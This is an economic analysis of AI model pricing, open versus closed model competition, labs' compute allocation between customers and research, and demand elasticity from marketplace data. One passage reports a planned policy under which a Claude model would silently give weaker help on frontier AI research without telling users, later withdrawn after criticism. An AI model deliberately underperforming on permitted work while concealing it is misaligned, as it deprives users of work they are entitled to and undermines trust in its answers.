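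Running an open model on one's own hardware takes more effort than changing a line of code. In Mozilla's survey, developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones. They complained more about infrastructure costs (27%) and security or compliance (26%) than about the models' performance (17%). Mozilla campaigns for open AI, which makes its report of these difficulties more credible. A company can avoid some of them by paying a hosting firm to run the model.

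Switching costs can also keep buyers on cheaper models. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that companies typically look for an open model that is good enough for a particular task and then don't replace it, because setting it up was expensive. A better frontier model would have to be worth paying for setup again.

### The price competition of autumn 2026

By September 2026 the labs were openly competing on cost. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, described one week of releases. On Monday, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.7 and promoted its performance for the price. On Tuesday, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which cost its top business customers half as much as the previous versions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day and said it cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Grok had lost much of its price advantage within a day.

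Earlier that month, Martindale (2026) had written in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models offered 90% of flagship capability for one-sixth of the cost. The value of that saving depends on which tasks a buyer needs done. Suppose a flagship model solves 80 of 100 test problems and a mid-tier model solves 72 of those 80. Buyers whose work resembles the 72 can use the cheaper model without losing anything, but it won't work for buyers whose work resembles the eight problems that only the flagship solves.

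Mozilla's figures give an idea of what the missing part contains. In September, Kimi K3 led on building web pages and nearly tied with OpenAI's best model on command-line tasks. Fable 5 led Kimi by 92 points on professional tasks such as reports and analyses. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time, so a buyer who chose Kimi would still often get the better answer.

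Some prices rose while others fell. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price rise for an open model. The labs have so far been able to afford their price cuts. Anthropic lost about $600 million to them in the third quarter, less than 4% of its revenue, though Opus 5.5 went on sale too late in the quarter to have had much effect. Mills cites research by Citadel Securities that found total spending on AI was rising as the price per token fell.

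### Why the market for hard tasks could still grow

People who expect demand for frontier models to last can accept nearly all of this. Better models can do tasks that no earlier model could, even as cheaper models become able to do the older ones. Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs a month and sends 50% of them to a frontier model. Two years later, it runs 10,000 a month and sends 10%. The frontier model's share has fallen, but its monthly jobs have doubled from 500 to 1,000.

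Something similar has happened to individual models on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model lost 96% of its revenue share in its first year, while the marketplace as a whole grew about twelvefold. Among the frontier models still on sale after a year, the typical one earned only 8% less than at the start. The marketplace grew unusually fast, and if it had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the fall in revenue share would have been 67% to 78%.

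By Mozilla's September estimates, the frontier's exclusive market was jobs that would take a person eight to twelve hours, because open models could also do shorter jobs and no model could do longer ones. The longest task that closed models can complete half the time had been doubling in length every 5.5 months, so their 4.4-month lead lets them take on tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

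If the ratio holds as models improve, the range that only closed models can cover moves up and widens. When their limit reaches 24 hours, that range will run from about 14 to 24 hours. Whether it is worth more than the old one depends on how much work of that length businesses have and what they will pay for it, which test scores don't measure.

The labs also have little time to profit from each advance. If open models follow within three to six months, a lab has only that long to earn a premium on a new ability before it needs another. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* draws the same conclusion from the small lead of frontier models over those that run on a home computer. A company can't easily hold its position without improving its model or offering something else, such as better integration with customers' software. A slowdown at the frontier would therefore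 hurt the labs even if their customers were satisfied.

### Two markets growing at different rates

Lambert argues in Interconnects that closed and open models will serve different markets, with the two economies "operating on different exponentials". A few labs will sell tightly integrated products to people who do demanding work, in an oligopoly much like today's cloud computing market. Companies will use open models in their own tools for narrow, repetitive tasks. Separate firms will supply the model, hosting and customisation, and because customers can replace any of them, prices will fall to commodity levels.

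The market for closed models has started growing first because of coding agents. Lambert expects the market for open models to take much longer, because it depends on AI spreading through the whole economy. Many businesses would already like to switch to open models, he writes, but the models aren't yet good enough at tasks unlike those they were trained on.

This view fits the evidence better than the claim that everyone will settle for cheap models, or that nobody will. Its weakness is that the markets are not fully separate. A router makes closed and open models compete for each job, and a job that needs a closed model in June may not need one by December. Open models can therefore hold down the price of closed ones even if each has its own customers.

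How long open models hold down the labs' prices depends on who pays to train them. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability. He expects open developers to eventually stop trying to match Claude and GPT, perhaps because their revenue can't cover the rising cost of research, and to focus on cheap, specialised models instead. If they did, fewer tasks would move from frontier models to cheap ones, and the labs could charge more for the tasks that stayed.

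## The case that labs will keep the frontier for their own use

Competition from cheap models gives a lab a reason to cut its prices, but it may also give the lab a reason to stop selling access to its best model and use it privately. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, made that argument in July 2026 in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. Dylan Patel reached a related conclusion in August, though he expects customers to pay more and more for each megawatt of compute. He expects labs to give customers a shrinking share of their compute anyway, because using it to build the next model will be worth more.

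### Building products with the best model

Kantrowitz argues that a lab's best strategy depends on the size of its lead. If one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell access to their models at a high markup. If several labs are about even, access becomes cheap, and most of the profit goes to companies that build the best products on the models or own the compute that runs them. Kantrowitz thinks the frontier is becoming crowded, with perhaps five to seven labs near the top, because Chinese developers release strong open-weight models and Google, Meta and SpaceX can invest without worrying much about profit.

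When Kantrowitz wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had a narrow lead. Such a lab might do best to keep its strongest model private and use it to build products that competitors can't match with older models. If it will eventually have to compete on products, it gains by starting with the best tools. Established software companies look vulnerable because old products and rigid organisations slow them down. Anthropic already sells Claude Code and Claude Design, and OpenAI has built its coding agent, Codex, into ChatGPT.

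Kantrowitz concedes the scenario may be unlikely. The lab would probably wreck its API revenue just as it was preparing to go public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea that same week, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands." OpenAI has since put GPT-6 Astra on general sale by the token.

A short lead also weakens the plan. If open models follow within three to six months, the software companies the lab shut out can soon run something as good, and they already have the customers. The lab would have only those months to build its products, find buyers and persuade them to switch.

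A lab that kept the frontier for itself would also have to do its customers' work better than they do. Dylan Patel has observed that Jane Street makes far more from its tokens than Anthropic does from selling them, but that alone is not a reason for Anthropic to take up trading. Suppose a trading firm pays $50 million a year for the output of one megawatt and makes $100 million from it. The lab has the same model but lacks the firm's traders, data and capital, so its own trading desk might make only $30 million, which is $20 million less than it would get by selling. A lab that withholds a general-purpose model also gives up sales in every industry, while it can enter only a few of them itself.

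AI research is the exception, because there the lab is the specialist.

### Research as a better use than sales

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel predicted that labs would "allocate less and less compute to inference over time", by which he meant inference for paying customers. He acknowledged that most people expect the opposite.

Patel imagined revenue per megawatt roughly doubling, to $60 million or $70 million a year. A lab could then keep selling 40% of its compute and return the profit to shareholders, or it could put more compute into building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). He thinks executives and boards would choose AGI research because they expect it to be far more profitable. In his view, the labs serve so many customers only because the income lets them expand their research.

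Patel offered two pieces of evidence. The first is that OpenAI uses Ultrafast, a high-speed version of GPT-5.6, for its own work. Patel believes this use is worth much more than selling it, but OpenAI still chose to sell some access. The second is that Anthropic was adding more compute every month, while its revenue was no longer growing as fast as in early 2026. He inferred that a rising share of the new capacity was going to research.

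Weak sales would also leave more chips for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because users disliked several of its models. Patel could therefore be right that the chips went to research but wrong about why. Research does take the larger part of Anthropic's compute spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers took an estimated third or less of it in the first half of the year.

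### "Closing the loop" as a business plan

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the form American companies usually have to file, describing their business and its risks, before they can sell shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the filing is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. That is a blunt paraphrase, though Mowshowitz has no obvious wish to flatter the company and complains that it plays down the dangers of AI in the filing.

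In a November video for investors, transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained in more detail why closing the loop would matter commercially. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company tries to maximise total effective compute, which is its physical capacity multiplied by every efficiency improvement. Anthropic calls each improvement a compute multiplier. With a fourfold multiplier, a lab can train a model that once took 100 units of compute with only 25, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400.

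The improvements multiply, so a doubling followed by a 50% gain triples effective compute. Anthropic expects Claude eventually to discover multipliers on its own, at an accelerating rate. If that happens, the first lab to do this could get ahead of a competitor with the same number of chips, which would explain why Anthropic treats the loop as necessary for survival.

Anthropic made these statements while trying to sell shares, so it had a reason to make the prospect sound close and lucrative. It also does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing's first amendment. The company was considering changing its safety policy to guarantee that people stay in control.

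*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a warning from the same amendment that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. The plan is therefore for a very fast loop that still includes people, and their speed will limit how much extra research a lab can get from extra chips.

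### The trade-off when compute is fixed

A lab has a fixed number of chips in any given month. To maximise its long-run profit, it should move capacity from customers to research until one more megawatt would add the same profit in either use. Let R(s) be the revenue from selling s megawatts and V(x) the value today of the future profit from x megawatts of research. A lab with K megawatts stops where V′(x) = R′(K − x).

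Profit from research comes later, if at all, so the lab has to discount it. Suppose the last megawatt would bring in $50 million from customers this year, and the lab wants a return of 20% a year. If the research pays off in three years, it must yield about $86 million to be worth as much. If it also has only an even chance of success, it must yield about $173 million when it succeeds. At the same odds, research that pays off after one year must yield only $120 million. Faster research can therefore justify taking chips from customers even if the eventual profit is no bigger.

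The case for giving research more compute depends on the value of the next megawatt, which may be small even if earlier megawatts were very useful. Dylan Patel said that when Anthropic had several gigawatts, it used less than 200 megawatts, for about two months, on the main training run for Mythos. Labs find it hard to coordinate more chips on a single run, and giving a model more practice attempts doesn't always improve it. Beyond that, extra chips are useful only if the lab has enough good ideas to test. Patel expects automated researchers to help labs use more compute.

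He doesn't think labs do this calculation, but SpaceX and Meta both face the choice between selling capacity and using it themselves. SpaceX, which has its own AI models, rented capacity to Anthropic and Google at prices that Patel thought would recover its construction costs within a year. A company whose models trail the leaders probably gains less from using another megawatt for research, so selling makes sense. By the same reasoning, a leading lab should keep more of its capacity.

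### When a lab can rent more

Suppose instead that a lab can rent unlimited compute for $12.5 million per megawatt a year. If a megawatt brings in $50 million a year from customers, that revenue covers its rent and the rent on three more, so more sales can fund more research. The lab can keep renting capacity for customers until the last megawatt earns only $12.5 million, and for research until the last megawatt is worth only that much to it, without either use taking compute from the other.

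This arithmetic can explain much of Patel's forecast even if labs give up no sales. To cover the rent on all its compute, a lab must sell a share of it equal to the rent per megawatt divided by the revenue per megawatt sold. The table leaves out salaries and other costs. The middle rent is Patel's upper limit for most deals at the end of 2027, and the highest is the top price SpaceX has charged.

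| Revenue per megawatt sold | Share to sell if rent is $12.5 million | If rent is $20 million | If rent is $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million | 36% | 57% | More than 100% |
| $50 million | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| $75 million | 17% | 27% | 53% |

At $35 million, the middle of Patel's estimate of present revenue, a lab must sell 36% of its compute to cover the rent. That is close to the 40% he thinks a typical lab sells. Anthropic spends roughly what it earns. According to Rijo, it had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, both small relative to its revenue.

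Patel expects labs' revenue to reach $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, possibly more. At $75 million and today's usual rent, a lab could serve customers with only a sixth of its compute and still pay for all of it. If rents rose to $40 million per megawatt, it would have to use more than half of its compute for customers.

In practice, a lab can't rent all the compute it wants at short notice. Rijo reports that Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term compute than for comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. Anthropic calls the compute market "intensely competitive", as quoted in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's capacity and also compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they could put their own needs first.

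Customers and researchers therefore compete for chips most directly over periods of a few months. Given a few years, a lab can sign contracts for enough capacity to serve both, unless the labs drive up rents by bidding against one another. Patel thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take most of the world's new compute.

Long contracts could also leave a lab with more compute than it can sell. By Rijo's count, Anthropic had made commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It owes that money even if sales disappoint. If they do, its researchers can use the idle chips for little more than the cost of running them, and research will take a larger share of compute even if nobody decided it was worth more than sales.

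### What it costs to withhold compute

Dwarkesh Patel illustrated the conflict with a hypothetical lab that has 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and can earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt it sells. To raise the share it uses for training and research from 60% to 70%, the lab would have to take two gigawatts away from its customers and give up $200 billion a year. Patel expected investors to ask why a company that already spent so much on training wanted to spend more.

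The $200 billion figure assumes that the price stays the same when the lab sells less. That would be true if demand were unlimited at $100 billion per gigawatt, meaning buyers would take any amount at that price and none at a higher one. More commonly, a smaller supply raises the price, which makes up for part of the lost volume.

In this example, the lab goes from selling eight gigawatts for $800 billion to selling six. If the elasticity of demand is a constant 2, cutting sales by a quarter raises the price by about 15% (0.75 to the power of −1/2 is 1.155). Each gigawatt then earns about $115.5 billion, for a total of $693 billion. The lab loses about $107 billion in revenue, instead of the $200 billion it would lose if the price stayed the same.

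| Elasticity of demand | Revenue per gigawatt after the cut | Total revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $133 billion | $800 billion | None |
| 2 | $115.5 billion | $693 billion | $107 billion |
| 5 | $106 billion | $636 billion | $164 billion |
| Unlimited | $100 billion | $600 billion | $200 billion |

If the elasticity of demand is 1, the higher price exactly offsets the lower volume, so the lab gets its two gigawatts of research compute without losing revenue. If the elasticity is below 1, the lab would earn more by selling less, even if it left the chips idle.

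The closer demand is to unlimited, the more revenue a lab gives up by withholding compute from customers. Dylan Patel believes that customers will want ever more from the best models, and also that labs will shift a growing share of their compute away from those customers. These views are in tension. If chips are scarce, both can be right only if the value of research rises even faster than what customers will pay.

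The stronger the demand for a lab's models, the more revenue it gives up for each megawatt of computing capacity it keeps for its own use, but the more money it has to rent replacement capacity.

A lab that wants more chips for its own use is usually better off renting them than taking them from customers. In Dwarkesh Patel's example, renting two more gigawatts would cost $25 billion a year at today's usual price and $80 billion at SpaceX's highest. Both are less than the $107 billion the lab would lose by taking that capacity from customers whose demand has an elasticity of 2. The lab should therefore cut sales only if nobody will rent it more chips, or if the rent is close to the sales it would lose.

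### Rivals who would take the customers

The relevant elasticity is the one a single lab faces, which is higher than the market's because a customer who finds Anthropic's price too high can buy from OpenAI without using any less AI. Anthropic would struggle to sustain the 15% price rise, and its loss would be closer to $200 billion. Some of that money would go to OpenAI, which could spend it on its own research.

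A chip shortage weakens this objection. If OpenAI has no spare capacity, it can't take on many of Anthropic's customers, and buyers competing for the remaining supply will pay both labs more. Anthropic then loses less, although OpenAI still gains from the higher price.

Rivals are a bigger problem for a lab that withholds the model itself. A lab can run copies of the same model for its customers and its researchers at once, so keeping the model private frees no chips unless the lab also cuts its sales. Suppose the lab in the example keeps selling eight gigawatts, but offers only an older model that earns $70 billion per gigawatt. It loses $240 billion a year, more than it would lose by giving up two gigawatts, and its researchers get no extra compute.

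Dylan Patel recognises this cost and adds that lower revenue per megawatt would leave the labs less able to outbid everyone else for compute. Even so, he can imagine Anthropic keeping for itself a model six months ahead of anything on the market if AI progress speeds up sharply. Its reasons would include safety, regulation and competitive advantage, since a six-month lead would mean a much larger gap in ability when progress is faster.

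A lab can also sell a model but reserve one use for itself. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, including work on training systems and AI chip design. Users would see no notice when this happened. In the document that Willison quotes, Anthropic said the reason was the models' growing ability to speed up their own development, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If that traffic earned the average rate, it accounted for only about $5 million of the company's $17 billion in third-quarter revenue.

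By that estimate, a lab could deny its competitors the most valuable research use of its model and keep nearly all of its sales. But the traffic figure doesn't measure the plan's effect on trust, since customers who can't tell when a model is deliberately underperforming have a reason to doubt its other answers too. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Anthropic backed down after widespread anger from researchers.

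### What investors can do about it

If a lab sold less in order to do more research, Dwarkesh Patel's imagined investors would see the lost revenue in every quarter's accounts. They would find it much harder to judge what the lab got in return, because most experiments produce nothing an outsider can price, and the lab has good reasons to keep the successful ones secret. They would have to trust the lab that the research was worth the lost revenue.

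Anthropic's shareholders will have little power to overrule such a decision. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. These arrangements don't oblige Anthropic to favour research, but they make it unlikely that shareholders who object to unsold compute could force a change.

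Investors still influence the company through the price of its shares and debt. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, about a seventh of the commitments that Rijo counts. Those commitments are spread over roughly two decades, and future revenue will cover many of them, but a lab whose revenue stopped growing would need outside money sooner. If investors thought it was wasting compute, they would charge more for that money.

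They can also make taking chips from customers unnecessary. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offers about 801 million new shares at an expected price of $70 to $78, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. At $12.5 million per megawatt, that would rent about 4.5 to 5 gigawatts for a year, more than twice what the lab in Dwarkesh Patel's example takes from its customers.

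### How sales and research feed each other

Over several years, a lab that sells less of its compute may end up with less for research. Suppose a lab has ten gigawatts, pays $12.5 billion a year for each and earns $50 billion a year from each one it sells. Again leaving out other costs, selling 40% of its capacity would leave it $75 billion a year to spend on more compute, while selling 25% would only cover the cost of the compute it already has.

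If a lab rents ten gigawatts and uses 40% of it to serve customers, it takes in $200 billion and pays $125 billion in rent. The remaining $75 billion will rent six more gigawatts the following year. Research gets six gigawatts in the first year and, if the split stays the same, 9.6 in the second. If the lab uses 25% to serve customers, revenue only just covers the rent, so research gets 7.5 gigawatts in both years. The lab that gives research a smaller share therefore has more compute for research by the second year.

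This result depends on finding six more gigawatts to rent at the old price. If none are available, the lab that sells 40% has $75 billion in spare cash but the same six gigawatts for research in both years, and it would have done more research by selling less. A lab that believes it is months away from closing the loop may also prefer an extra 1.5 gigawatts now to an extra 2.1 next year, particularly if it thinks a rival is just as close.

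Research can also create capacity for customers. In Dwarkesh Patel's example, the lab cuts customers' share from eight gigawatts to six. If the extra research lets it produce a third more tokens per megawatt, customers get as many tokens as before. Not every compute multiplier would have this effect, because one that reduces the compute needed to train a model may not reduce the compute needed to run it.

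In the November video, Anthropic gave an example of its own model easing the shortage of chips. Each type of chip needs its own specialised software, and preparing Claude for a new one had previously taken dozens of engineers months. In 2026, Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Anthropic could then train and serve Claude on a fourth family of chips, which gave it another supplier to rent from or bargain with.

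## What prices and usage data show about demand

In Dwarkesh Patel's example, a lab that moves two gigawatts from customers to research loses between nothing and $200 billion a year, depending on how strongly buyers respond to price. Patel assumed this elasticity, but economists have begun to estimate it. They mostly use data from companies that pass customers' requests to many models, because the labs don't publish how much they sell at each price.

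### Where the figures come from

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. They had a record of each request, including the model, the number of tokens and the customer's billing country, but not its text. They relied on a Google text classifier to identify what requests were about, which OpenRouter ran on a random sample of about 0.25% of requests.

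Closed models processed about 70% of tokens over the year. Open-weight models reached about a third by late 2025, and Aubakirova and colleagues described roughly 30% as the equilibrium, which was probably premature. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used public data on the same marketplace and shows that the open-weight share rose from 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

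*State of AI* has five authors, three from OpenRouter and two from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. OpenRouter charges customers a fee of about 5% of what they spend and benefits when they use many models. These interests are more likely to have biased the paper's interpretation than its usage counts.

The bigger problem is that OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, many of them at young companies, and nearly half of its tokens in late 2025 were used for programming.

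### Tokens and money

Selland (2026) collected OpenRouter's daily figures from early August to mid-September for *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* About 80% of tokens went to models with an input price below $1 per million tokens, and 3.3% went to models at $5 or more. Selland, who writes the newsletter Differential Factor, had expected cheap models to dominate.

Token counts alone can understate demand for the best models, because labs earn more from each expensive token. If the three price bands average $0.30, $2 and $10 per million tokens, a token in the top band brings in about 33 times as much revenue as one in the bottom band.

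| Input price of the model | Share of tokens | Assumed average price per million | Revenue per 100 million tokens sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | 80% | $0.30 | $24.00 | 26.5% |
| $1 to $5 | 16.7% | $2.00 | $33.40 | 36.9% |
| $5 or more | 3.3% | $10.00 | $33.00 | 36.5% |

The most expensive 3.3% of tokens bring in more revenue than the cheapest 80%, and would as long as their average price stayed above about $7.27 per million. The assumed prices are reasonable, since a job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs an average of $10.91 per million tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.19 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Real averages would be lower because labs charge much less for input they have recently processed and stored.

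The share of tokens in each price band depends on which price defines the bands. When Selland sorted the same tokens by the models' output prices, the share below $1 fell to 57% and the share above $5 rose to 10.5%.

Vercel runs a gateway between companies' software and the labs' models. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Anthropic processed 30% of the gateway's tokens in July and received 65% of the spending. Four open-weight developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, together processed 36% of the tokens and received 8.6% of the spending. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending.

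Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so the difficulty of switching doesn't explain why they paid Anthropic 4.4 times as much per token as they paid other providers. But Vercel values all requests at list price, which overstates the premium if Anthropic gives larger discounts than its competitors.

Selland also shows that when usage is grouped by price band, a price cut can easily be mistaken for buyers abandoning expensive models. The share of tokens going to models at $5 or more fell from 6.1% to 2.4%, and their volume fell by 34% while the whole market grew by 68%. The volume fell because one developer cut a popular model's price from $5 to $2.50 and then to $2, which moved it into a lower band. If that model had stayed in the top band, the band's volume would have risen by 2%.

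After that correction, the band no longer shows a collapse, but it is still weak. It grew by 2% while the market grew by 68%, so its share fell from 6.1% to about 3.7% as nearly all the new work went to cheaper models.

Spending by large American companies also weakened that summer. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, which companies use to manage their spending. The price these companies paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, and the share of their usage going to frontier models fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. The top 1% of spenders, which provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

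The cut in spending is the most worrying of these figures for the labs, because it comes from the customers they depend on and is measured in dollars. But it covers a single month, just after OpenAI cut some prices sharply. If the average price these companies paid fell by more than 10%, they bought more tokens than before.

### Why comparing models does not measure elasticity

Aubakirova and colleagues report that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If this is read as a price elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, price would hardly affect use, and any price cut would reduce the labs' revenue by nearly the same percentage.

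The figure comes from comparing different models. Better models both cost more and attract more use, so differences in quality can hide the effect of price. Suppose an ordinary model costs $1 per million tokens, a better one costs $5, and each sells 100 billion tokens a week. Suppose also that the better model would sell 500 billion at $1. Charging five times as much cuts its sales to a fifth, so the true elasticity is 1, but comparing the two models gives an elasticity of 0 because their sales are equal.

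To get around this, Demirer and colleagues used the fact that many companies host the same open-weight model at different prices. The trained parameters are identical, so a difference in sales between two hosts can't come from a difference between models. They made three estimates from 32,539 observations, each recording one host's sales of one model on one day.

| Where the differences in price come from | Elasticity | Standard error |
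|---|---|---|
| Different models and different hosts | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The same model at different hosts and on different days | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| One host's price changes, compared with other hosts of that model on the same day | 1.11 | 0.22 |

Controlling for the model doubles the estimated elasticity, so the bias was large. Demirer and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.11 because it also accounts for lasting differences between hosts, such as reliability. At that elasticity, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the data don't establish whether a price cut raises or lowers revenue.

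The elasticity of the whole market should be lower still. A host that cuts its price can win customers from other hosts of the same model, but not if they all cut their prices. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that cheaper tokens are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. Investors who expect demand for chips to keep growing often cite the opposite outcome, the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource.

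An elasticity near 1 is surprisingly low for identical products. If customers checked prices every morning, they would all move to the cheapest host that was fast and reliable enough. The estimate probably reflects how few of them check more than how much AI they would buy at a permanently lower price. Demirer and colleagues similarly say that companies need time to decide how much to use the models, and they don't rule out a much larger response over years.

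Part of the response comes from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers. When a customer hasn't picked a host, the software often chooses one, partly by price. The method also can't measure demand for Claude or GPT, because all sellers of a closed model charge nearly the same price for it.

Fradkin works at Amazon and Boston University, and two of his three co-authors work at Microsoft. Both companies sell access to AI models and would benefit if people believed that lower prices bring much higher spending. The study's evidence is against that belief, so bias in favour of the two companies is less of a concern.

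### What happens when a better model arrives

When a new model launches at its predecessor's price, the change in usage is a rough test of demand for quality. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues compared usage in the 20 days before and after the launch, and found that use of the old model fell by about as much as use of the new one rose. Buyers preferred the better model, but they didn't buy noticeably more tokens because of it.

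By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model well short of the frontier, gained users without visibly taking them from other popular models, and total use rose with it. Fradkin's earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), also found that some releases mainly attract new users and others mainly replace existing models.

Demirer and colleagues found no clear change in OpenRouter's overall growth after most major releases. Twenty days is too short for a company to invent a new use for a better model, and token counts don't measure how much more buyers would have paid. But if each improvement at the frontier immediately opened up a large amount of new work, some of that work should have appeared in the totals.

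What people pay varies widely with the kind of work. In late 2025, developers on OpenRouter paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results), 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. The legal figure does not fit the argument that buyers will pay most where mistakes are expensive and hard to notice. Law firms may pay much more under their own contracts, but the developers who built legal software on OpenRouter mostly chose cheap models.

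### A discount that came close to an experiment

In July 2026, OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna (the cheapest). From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers could use Terra and Luna at half price. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its own list prices, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributed the cuts to more efficient software. That makes the cuts more useful as evidence about demand, since a price that falls because costs have fallen isn't a reaction to weak demand.

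With both price cuts, Luna cost 90% less than at launch and Terra 60% less, while Sol stayed at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discount with daily use in the weeks before it.

| Model | Price, as a multiple of the old price | Tokens, as a multiple of the old volume | Spending, as a multiple of the old spending | Elasticity, allowing for Sol's growth |
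|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.10 | 13.8 | 1.38 | 1.1 |
| Terra | 0.40 | 5.6 | 2.24 | 1.8 |
| Sol | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 | – |

The elasticities are calculated after dividing each model's growth by Sol's 1.11, which assumes that Terra and Luna would otherwise have grown as Sol did. Luna's elasticity is ln(13.8 ÷ 1.11) ÷ ln(10), or about 1.1. The calculation applies the larger price reductions to the whole period, although customers got only the 50% discount for the first three days.

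Customers spent more on both models after the reductions, which is the first sign in this section of a price elasticity above one for a closed model. But the models had been on sale for less than three weeks before the discount, so many people may have been trying them for the first time. Customers could also have brought work forward to do it while the discount lasted.

These figures measure demand for one model, and the labs as a group gain less if its new customers came from competitors. OpenRouter argues that roughly three-quarters of the gain came from other labs. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while the share of OpenAI's competitors fell by 5.3 percentage points.

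A falling share doesn't prove that the competitors lost any work. Suppose Terra and Luna have 0.7 tokens of a 100-token market and the competitors have 92.9. If customers buy 7.7 more tokens from Terra and Luna and the same amount as before from everyone else, Terra and Luna's share rises to 7.8%. The competitors' share falls by 6.6 points to 86.3%, even though their sales haven't changed. Their actual share fell by less than that, and OpenRouter notes that use of the other labs' models rose slightly. The discount could have created mostly new demand, or it could have taken work from competitors whose sales were growing for other reasons. The shares alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

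The rise is weak evidence that the lower price increased demand. When the half-price offer ended on 14 August, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, yet their average daily volume over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. Demand was growing for reasons unrelated to price, such as customers putting finished products into service.

### Growth is not a response to price

Vercel's monthly totals also combine the effect of price with other growth in use. In July, tokens rose by 59% and spending by 37%, so the average price fell by about 14% (1.37 ÷ 1.59 = 0.86). If the lower price caused all the extra use, elasticity would be about 3, far above any of the careful estimates.

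The same calculation gives absurd answers for other months. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) covers May, and its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June.

| Month in 2026 | Tokens | Spending | Average price | Elasticity if price explained everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | +20% | +43% | +19% | −1.0 |
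| June | +29% | +27% | −2% | 16 |
| July | +59% | +37% | −14% | 3.1 |

The monthly changes in usage must reflect more than price, because buyers did not switch from preferring higher prices in May to extreme price sensitivity in June. July's true elasticity depends on how much the gateway's token usage would have grown at June's prices. The elasticity is about 1.6 if usage would have grown by 25%, and about 0.6 if it would have grown by 45%. The lower price raised total spending only if spending would otherwise have grown by less than 37%, its actual growth.

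Even this assumes that labs cut their prices. Vercel calculates that the average price would have been almost unchanged if customers had kept June's mix of models. It fell because a growing share of the work went to cheap models. For example, GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, made up 85% of the volume that OpenAI added in July. A company that starts sorting its email with GPT-5-Nano lowers the average price even if no lab changes its prices, so the fall was a result of what customers bought, not the reason they bought it.

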